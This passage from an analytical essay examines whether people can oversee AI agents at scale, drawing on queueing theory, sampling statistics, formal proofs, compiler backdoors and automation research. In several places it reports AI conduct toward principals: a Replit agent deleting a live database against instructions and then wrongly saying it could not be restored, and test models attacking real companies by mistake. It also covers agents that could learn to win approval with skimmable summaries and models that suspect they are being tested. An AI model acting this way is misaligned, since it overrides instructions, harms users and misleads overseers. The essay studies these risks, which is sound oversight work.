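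US regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation of the 2010 flash crash, and five years after the crash prosecutors charged another trader with contributing to it. The pause in trading stopped the fall only because it didn't require anyone to understand the cause first. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, which made some of the damage reversible and so, in effect, lengthened the time to harm.

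Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, had more time and used it badly. On 1 August 2012 it was running new trading software on eight servers, but a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of them. Orders reaching that server set off a disused function that kept buying and selling without registering that the orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes Knight made about four million trades and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, engineers trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those as well.

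Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, shutting everything down after five minutes, without knowing the cause, would have limited the loss to around $50 million. The inequality is therefore too crude for damage that builds up, because a late response can still prevent much of it. The case also shows that a hurried attempt to understand the cause can do more harm than making no attempt.

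A coding agent may finish doing damage before a person can see that anything is wrong. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The command finished in moments, so Lemkin could not have interrupted it however closely he watched. The agent then reported, wrongly, that the data could not be restored, which made the situation harder to understand. Lemkin recovered the data by rolling the database back to a saved copy. Replit afterwards separated the databases that its agents develop on from live ones, so that a similar mistake would destroy only test data.

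### A billion decisions a month

Lemkin was watching one agent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, reports that about 30,000 agents were running at the same time on one of the company's platforms in August 2026, and that they made more than a billion decisions. Automatic checks blocked about one decision in 47,000. Monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 cases reached people. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic tracks oversight partly because agents now pass dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents, so one request can start a great deal of activity that the person who made it never sees.

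Reviewing a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take about 2.8 million hours. A person who works 160 hours a month could review 57,600 decisions in that time, so finishing within a month would take about 17,400 people, while Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees. Ten seconds is also barely enough time to see what a command does, let alone why the agent chose it.

Reading only the flagged transcripts looks more practical. At five minutes each, 100,000 a week would occupy about 210 people full time. But transcripts can be very long, and at an hour each they would occupy 2,500 people. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigation of a single break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, covered roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators used AI agents to help analyse them, but those agents repeatedly left out evidence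 and expressed too much confidence.

Other AI systems therefore do most of the monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

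### Why queues grow so fast

A reviewer who can keep up on average may still fall far behind. Suppose the utility's engineer had to check all forty daily revisions, which arrived at random during her eight-hour shift and took her ten minutes each on average. The checks would take 400 of her 480 minutes, so she would seem to have time for a few more.

The standard model of a queue with one server shows what would happen. If *s* is the average time a review takes and *u* is the share of her time that reviews fill, the average time from a revision's arrival to the end of its review is

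*s* / (1 − *u*)

| Revisions per shift | Share of her time in use | Average time until a revision is checked |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 36 | 75% | 40 minutes |
| 40 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 46 | 96% | 4 hours |
| 47 | 98% | 8 hours |
| 48 or more | 100% | No limit |

Going from 40 revisions to 46 adds 15% to her work but quadruples the delay, because revisions arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others. When five arrive together, she needs spare time afterwards to clear them, and she can't use the half hour she had free that morning. The closer she is to full capacity, the less spare time she has, so one bunch is still waiting when the next arrives.

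The formula assumes that arrivals and review times vary randomly in a particular way, and that the backlog carries over from one shift to the next. Steadier arrivals would shorten the delays, but in any queue with much variation, delays rise steeply when reviewers are busy nearly all the time. A manager who cuts reviewers' idle time, as might be sensible on a production line, will therefore cause this steep rise in delays.

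Queues also affect the intervention condition, because the time a warning waits is part of the time to notice. If a revision takes effect before anyone has checked it, a four-hour queue lets a faulty one run for about four hours longer. Holding every revision until the engineer approves it prevents this but also delays good revisions, including repairs. She can shorten the queue by spending less time on each revision, but people under pressure easily get into the habit of approving things unread.

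### Amdahl's law and the review of code

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If a software change takes six hours to write and four to review and test, an agent that writes the code eight times faster cuts the total from 10 hours to 4.75, a speedup of about 2.1 times. Even if writing took no time, review and testing would still take four hours, so the speedup could not exceed 2.5 times.

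Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May. Anthropic says that lines of code overstate the gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that AI let them produce about four times as much. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. These figures fall in the order Amdahl's law would predict, but they don't confirm it because they measure different things.

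*When AI builds itself* presented code review as a likely next bottleneck, which would arise if people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. By October, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) had reported a broader finding in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*: human attention now limited what agents could produce. In August, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week just to read what their agents wrote.

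*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast agents would shorten a session by only a fifth, while halving the wait for people would shorten it by two fifths. A company that wants more speed will therefore try to speed up the human part first. Staff have already begun to reorganise that part. The share of their interactive sessions spent managing agents, for example by building tools to keep track of them, rose from 10% to 22%.

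Idle agents aren't necessarily a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An employee who divides her time equally among five agents is busy all day, yet each agent is idle for 80% of it. The figure shows that people are scarce relative to agents, but it doesn't measure how much useful work the company is losing.

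Review has slowed at other firms too, although the better-known figures are from 2025. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes and that their review times rose by 91%. Security teams have a similar problem. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software, one model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and there were then too few people to fix them.

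Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as showing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That can be true even if human attention is scarce, because human review limits output only while a company requires it. Anthropic's engineers do not have eight times as many hours to read eight times as much code, so they must be reading some of it faster, leaving some unread, or passing some to machines. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

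### Whether sampling is enough

A supporter of agents can fairly say that nobody needs to read a billion decisions, just as nobody inspects every bolt that leaves a factory. People could check a random sample and save their full attention for the riskiest actions.

A person can put an upper bound on a system's fault rate by checking a fairly small random sample of its decisions. Suppose a share *f* of decisions is faulty. The chance that *n* random decisions are all sound is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*nf*) when *f* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *nf* is about 3. So if *n* random decisions contain no faults, one can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

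To show that faults are rarer than one in 47,000, the rate at which Anthropic's checks block decisions, reviewers would have to check about 141,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no faults. At ten seconds per decision, the review would take one person 392 hours, or under two and a half months of work. The sample would be the same size whether the agents made ten million decisions or a billion.

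The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they miss half, the sample has to be twice as large. It also assumes that the fault rate stays the same, which is doubtful at the utility, where there are forty revisions a day. The sample must also come from everything the agents do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for eleven months, the filters meant to stop a model from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside workers gave feedback on Anthropic's models. A random sample of the traffic passing through the filters, however large, would have contained none of those conversations.

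A fault rate of one in 47,000 still leaves about 21,000 faults per billion decisions. If each cost $10 to fix, the total would be about $213,000, which most companies would accept. A single mistake on the scale of Knight Capital's would cost over two thousand times as much. A sample of 141,000 decisions from a billion would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including that mistake, and a reviewer would probably read it after the money was lost. To show by the rule of three that such mistakes happen less than once in a billion decisions, reviewers would have to read three billion decisions and find no such mistakes.

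Rare failures of this sort have already occurred. Live in the Future's *141,006 Test Sessions. 3 Escaped Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed all 141,006 cybersecurity test sessions it had run in the first half of 2026 and found three in which its models had attacked real companies by mistake. That is one in 47,002, and its similarity to the share of blocked decisions is a coincidence. A review of a random tenth of the sessions would have had a 73% chance of finding none of the three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The underlying rate is uncertain even after a full review, because three cases give a 95% confidence interval of about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

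Risk tiers deal with this better than plain sampling because they put more scrutiny where a single mistake could be disastrous. In August 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's monitors covered 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only about 0.02% of the traffic outside the riskier categories. People could review decisions in a similar way before they take effect. If one decision in 100,000 went to a person for a half-hour review, a billion decisions a month would produce 10,000 cases. About 31 full-time reviewers could handle them, plus a few more to keep the queue short.

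Oversight then depends on how accurately the software sorts decisions. If a billion decisions included 1,000 that could do irreversible damage, and the software sent 99% of those to a person, ten would still go through unread. Sorting is also difficult because the danger of an action often depends on the circumstances. The command that wiped Lemkin's records would have been routine on a test database. Software that sorted commands by their wording would have put it in the same tier on either database, unless it also knew which one was live.

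## Checking designs that no person fully understands

An overseer who can't read every decision can check the software that makes them before it goes into service. At the water utility, one thorough check of a software revision could replace checks on the thousands of pump settings it then chooses. The engineer can't follow the code, but she doesn't need to follow it for some purposes.

### Testing, proof and understanding

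She can test the revision by running it in a simulator, or at one quiet station, and watching the pressure. She can ask for a proof that it does what its specification requires in every situation the specification covers. Or she can try to understand why it works, well enough to predict what it will do in a situation nobody has tried.

Tests cover only a tiny fraction of what can happen. If each of the 60 stations can run its pumps at ten speeds, there are 10^60 combinations. A simulator that had run a billion every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than one in 10^33.

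A proof can cover all of them, sometimes in a few lines. Suppose the agents' code calculates a target pressure *s* by some method that nobody at the utility can follow, and a last line of software then sends the pumps the command

min(6, max(2, *s*))

The command is 2 bar if *s* is below 2, 6 bar if *s* is above 6, and *s* otherwise. It therefore always lies between 2 and 6 bar, no matter what code produced *s*. But the guarantee applies only to the command. If a main has burst, the pressure in people's kitchens may be close to zero whatever command the pumps receive.

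Testing lets the engineer accept or reject a design for conditions like those she tried. With a proof, she can rule out a particular failure even in conditions that have never occurred. She, or somebody she can call, needs to understand the software to repair it, adapt it to a new reservoir or notice that the specification has left something out. She still needs tests and proofs when she understands the design, because a person who knows exactly why a pump rule works can still type 60 instead of 6.0.

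### Chips that work without an explanation

Radio chips contain small metal structures that filter, split and combine signals. Engineers usually design these structures by adjusting the dimensions of a familiar layout (*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from Princeton). In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), from Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, started from the performance they wanted. They divided the available area into small squares, each either metal or empty, and trained a neural network to predict how a given pattern would affect radio waves. They then used an algorithm to search for patterns with the right effect. Even a grid of 25 by 25 squares allows about 10^188 patterns, very few of which a person would think to draw.

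The resulting shapes look like random blotches. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the Princeton group, said that people could not really understand them, though they could work better than conventional designs.

Engineers can rely on such a part because it is unusually easy to test. A passive metal structure responds in proportion to the signal it receives, and its response to two signals together is the sum of its responses to each. Engineers can therefore send a signal into each port in turn, measure what leaves every port, and calculate how the part will respond to any combination of signals at that frequency. A part with four ports requires 16 measurements. Software lacks this property, so a revision can handle 5,000 patterns of demand correctly and fail on the next.

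Later work has used the same method. *AI-Powered Inverse Design of Ku-Band SIW Resonant Structures* (2025) describes filters for a band that satellites use. A correction step reduced the average squared error of the network's predictions by about 24%, and measurements of the manufactured filters agreed with the predictions. A Florida team has designed a microwave power splitter without a fixed starting layout, according to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*.

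ZME Science warned that faults in AI-designed chips may be harder to trace and correct than faults in chips that people designed. The designer of an ordinary filter knows which dimension sets its frequency and can adjust that dimension. The owner of an AI-designed filter may have to run the design search again, which is often quick and cheap, and replace the filter instead of repairing it. This works for a part that engineers can test completely and swap without disturbing anything else. It would work much less well for the utility's pump software, because sixty stations depend on it and nobody can test it as thoroughly.

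### Tests and behaviour in use

Software can pass its tests without exploiting flaws in them and still not be good enough to use. In 2025 METR gave an AI model 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge as it stood, usually because the documentation, the added tests or the code quality fell short. Newer models write better code, so the 38% is out of date, but their code can still pass without being usable if the tests measure only part of what the project's maintainers care about.

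Simulators can mislead in a similar way. In a 2026 experiment, AI agents had to estimate a material's properties with help from a simulator. They did not know that it left out some of the real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides of the sample. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable. They measured where the simulator was accurate, then relied on it only there. The utility's engineer could do the same by comparing the simulated pressure with real gauge readings, particularly on hot days and during fires, when an error would do the most harm.

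Recent AI models also often suspect when they are being tested, so their good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. A fairly small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of Lean's logic.

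The proof is correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had already vetted the wording. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof itself.

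Hardly anyone can say why the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis works. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to 60,000 pages and that Alpöge published no paper explaining the ideas. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or to be responsible for it. The association also says that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct, but it wrote this on the day of the release, before the checkers' results were out.

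Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. Mathematicians have long relied on authority in this way, because few read the long proofs their own work depends on. A sceptic can at least run a Lean checker on her own computer, which is better than taking a referee's word.

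Mathematicians can use the result straight away. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those now hold without that condition. Mathematicians can't yet adapt the method to related problems, because nobody has extracted one from the code. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight. Alpöge's file isn't a proof by that definition, but this doesn't matter to anyone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true.

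The distinction between knowing that a design is correct and understanding it matters more when somebody has to answer questions about it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding "the problem, the area, or the motivations". Each paper now needs a video in which an author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so the conference seems to want more than correctness. A utility has a similar reason to ask that somebody be able to explain its pump software, because it will eventually have to change that software.

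### When the specification leaves something out

A proof shows only that a design meets its specification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, because the kernel cannot compare it with what the mathematician meant.

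Here the mistake would soon come to light, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake is harder to catch when the statement is true but isn't the one intended. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and according to Xena, 290 results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed so.

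Errors can also enter when an AI system translates a written argument into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof can still be valid, but that doesn't show that the written proof is valid, so people who read the written proof may learn an argument that no computer has checked.

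At the utility, suppose the agents produce software with a proof that every customer's pressure will stay between 2 and 6 bar, for any demand the city has ever recorded. To save electricity, the software refills a hilltop reservoir less often, so water that used to wait there for one day now waits for four. The chlorine that keeps it free of germs decays over time. If the water starts with *c* milligrams per litre and the decay rate is *k* per day, the amount left after *t* days is

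*c* × e^(−*kt*)

With *c* at 1 and *k* at 0.5, 0.61 milligrams remain after one day but only 0.14 after four, which is below the World Health Organization's recommended minimum of 0.2. People could fall ill even though the pressure stayed within its limits and the proof was sound. The managers had specified pressure and cost because those were what they worried about. Under the old schedule, the water had never stood long enough to make anyone think of adding a rule about chlorine.

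Adding that rule would prevent this failure, but the agents might then save money by reversing the flow in an old main, which stirs up rust. No one can prove that the list of requirements is complete. The utility is more likely to find missing requirements if it asks a water chemist and the former station crews what they would object to, and measures things the agents aren't told to optimise, such as complaints about the taste.

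The city might also ask the agents to write the specification and the tests. They would probably think of chlorine and many other things that a busy manager would miss. But if they misunderstand what the city needs, the same misunderstanding is likely to affect the software, the specification and the tests, and the software will pass every check. Somebody still has to compare the specification with what people want. A second group of agents could do it, but then somebody has to decide what those agents should look for, which raises the original problem again.

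Checking a specification instead of the design saves work because the specification is usually much shorter. Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes far less time than reading 17 million lines. The amount of work saved depends on what people have already checked. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since mathematicians already knew what the answer should be. The utility has no such evidence. A specification that omits chlorine is easier to satisfy than one that includes it, so a successful proof would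 not alert the managers to the omission.

### Trusting tools that build tools

Checking also relies on tools, and a flaw in a tool can hide a flaw in whatever the tool checks or builds. Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) gives an extreme example, a compiler flaw that Thompson built in three stages. This flaw worries people who fear hidden loyalties in AI models.

1. He pointed out that a program can print an exact copy of its own text, along with any extra material it contains.
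2. He showed that a compiler written in its own language can retain something its text no longer shows. To make the compiler recognise "\v" as a symbol for the vertical tab, he once had to write in the tab's code number, 11. After compiling that version, he could replace the number with "\v", and from then on only the compiled program contained the 11.
3. He gave the compiler two hidden rules. When it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept a password that he knew. When it compiled a new compiler, it inserted both rules again. He then deleted the rules from the text.

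Thompson concluded that you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself. He had written a compiler that secretly inserted a backdoor into programs it compiled, and research!rsc's *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) describes running it. People now use it mainly as a thought experiment about long chains of tools, such as AI systems that build their successors.

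*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a way to detect a hidden rule in a compiler. The method compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler of unrelated origin, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect is clean, the final program should match it bit for bit, because both are what a clean version of that compiler produces from its own source. A hidden rule in the suspect would show up as a difference. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions, chiefly that the second compiler doesn't contain the same flaw and that compiling the same source code twice gives the same result. He demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and one with a deliberate flaw.

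A match shows that the program corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read that code. The method is therefore of limited use for AI models, whose behaviour comes from billions of trained numbers with no readable source to compare them with. It applies more directly to the ordinary software that agents write.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple sequence of numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of Nanoda, an independent checker. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that the proof exploited both. Two checkers that each miss one bad proof in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000 if their misses were random, but that calculation fails when a capable system searches for a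 proof that gets past both.

Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who has worked on proof checkers for decades, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura, Lean's creator, reported that further bugs had been found in Lean's kernel and that Nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This is evidence that a second checker can help, but the people who found the bugs were looking for them, so it isn't the example from ordinary use that Paulson lacked.

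Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude wrote under close human supervision, together with a proof that any mathematics it accepts is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler that builds con-leche could still have bugs, so the team used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has its own compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both compilers, which is close to Wheeler's reasoning.

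Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof, which Claude had also helped to write. Lean's official kernel and checkers from outside groups accepted it too, so a mistake that Claude made in both the proof and the checking would not have been enough to get a faulty proof past all of them. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

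### Is oversight impossible in principle?

Some writers argue that the problem cannot be solved because a general check is mathematically impossible. They rely mainly on Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no algorithm can determine, correctly and in finite time for every program, whether the program has that property.

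*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the same kind of reasoning to AI. It appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.

1. A superintelligent machine could run any program that any computer can run, on any input.
2. At least one thing it could do, in a finite time, would harm people.
3. Containing it requires a procedure that examines any program and input, and always determines whether running them would harm people.
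4. Suppose that such a procedure exists. Give it a program that first carries out some harmless calculation and then does the harmful thing. That program harms people if, and only if, the calculation finishes.
5. The procedure could therefore determine whether any calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.
6. So the procedure in step 3 cannot exist, and nobody can guarantee containment.

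Steps 4 and 5 are sound, but step 3 requires a verdict on every possible program, which an overseer doesn't need. She can use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown" and reject any program it can't prove safe, although this means losing some harmless ones. The checker can prove that the command keeps pump pressure between 2 and 6 bar, whatever code calculates *s*. If that code hasn't finished after one second, a timer can send the previous command again, so the engineer doesn't need to find out whether the code would ever finish.

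Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence couldn't be useful under such restrictions, since problems like epidemics and poverty require it to take in the state of the whole world. The two sides disagree mainly on this point. An AI system may need to work without such restrictions while it looks for an answer, but the answer it delivers can be a limited program with a proof attached. Con-leche is one such program, and a very general AI system wrote it. People can also make the system find the proof, which may be extremely hard, and run the checker themselves, which is much easier.

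The reply is weaker for an agent that acts in the world continually, by sending emails or negotiating with a supplier. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything such an agent might do, so there is no precise safety claim to prove. This problem is separate from Rice's theorem, and a faster computer or a better algorithm wouldn't solve it.

For pump software, the utility can choose to refuse every revision that comes without a proof, but it would then give up whatever savings depend on designs that the agents can't prove safe.

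## What supervising automation does to the supervisor

If the utility installs a revision without a proof, it relies on the engineer to notice when the revision malfunctions and to take over the pumps. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in the early 1980s that supervising automation makes people worse at both tasks, especially when the automation is good.

### The ironies of automation

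*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, describes designers who see operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and with watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The utility's engineer now sets the pressure only when a main has burst and the agents can't cope.

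Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of the plant, and both fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has spent a year only watching may be a novice again. If the pressure swings after she takes over, she will also find it hard to tell whether the network or her own corrections are causing it. Because she takes over only when something is wrong, she needs more skill than she would on an ordinary day.

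She also needs to know what the network is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way, so she needs longer to understand the fault, even though she has little time.

Relying on an operator to watch the system closely is impractical. Experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

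The first supervisors of an automated plant can rely on what they learned running it by hand, but their successors don't have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Airliners have become both more automated and much safer since she wrote, so the gains from automation can outweigh the loss of skill. But airlines also regularly train their pilots in simulators, which was one of the remedies she proposed.

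Several terms for parts of this problem are now common:

- *Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening around a system and understanding what it means. An engineer who has it knows that the hilltop reservoir is low and that a large fire would empty it.
- *Complacency* is checking less because the automation has usually been right.
- *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. A complacent engineer doesn't look at the gauge, while a biased one looks and believes the software anyway.
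- *Approval fatigue* sets in when people have to click "approve" so often that they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts it.
- The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who have been watching a system take over less well than people who have been running it. It can affect someone who is formally in the loop, such as an engineer who approves every major revision but has lost track of the network.

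### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. A user has to pursue her own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans and actions faster than she can read them. She falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code that passes its tests is correct. The shortcuts usually work, so she gets less practice at careful judgement and is less likely to catch the next failure.

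Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, which Bainbridge's machines did not pose, because developers often train AI models on people's reactions to them. Suppose a rested engineer approves 95% of good revisions and 20% of bad ones. An agent rewarded for each approval is then 75 percentage points more likely to earn a reward for a good revision than for a bad one. If a tired engineer approves 98% of the good revisions and 90% of the bad ones, the difference shrinks to 8 points, and the agent may gain more by writing a confident summary that is easy to skim than by improving its work. Such summaries encourage the engineer to check even less, which weakens the training signal further.

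They present this loop as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a working system. Developers could interrupt it by comparing approvals with an independent measure of quality. They could also reward agents for passing tests rather than for getting approval, but then the agents would learn nothing about requirements the tests omit, such as the chlorine in the utility's water.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine judge pages, while people supervising an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but only experiments can show how much ability people lose in the meantime.

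### Three kinds of oversight in a biology laboratory

Even attentive experts can struggle to see what an agent has done. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine research tasks. (Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two works aren't independent.)

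In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, but when the team audited its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Checking only the answer would have missed this, but reading the full record can be slow. In another study that Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, a total of 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

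Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, had a quick check that could be used while such an analysis was running, which was to plot the left and right legs and see whether they alternated as they should. But the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look right. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so the example shows what kind of error a person monitoring them live would have to look for, but not how often people would spot it.

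The team also debated how much to steer an agent beforehand. With a short prompt, the agent had to guess the method and could get it wrong. A detailed prompt might "smuggle a solution" into the test, and in ordinary use, writing one would take up much of the time scientists hoped to save.

This was one laboratory, and Passi and Singh don't report how often people missed errors. But the scientists recognised the shortcut with the fly because they knew how to do the analysis themselves. Someone who had never done it might have seen nothing wrong in the same record.

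### Studies of skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, August 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspected growths. They compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) classifies this as an early signal because the study had no control group and the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

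A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from 24% lower odds of finding one to 12% higher, so a modest loss remains possible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI.

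Experiments on programming have clearer designs, because researchers assigned people to groups at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them, and gave half the developers an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster. Within that group, developers who asked for explanations or worked to understand the code averaged between 65% and 86%, while those who relied on the AI to write or fix it averaged between 24% and 39%. They chose how to use the AI, though, so the higher scorers may have learned more because they were more curious.

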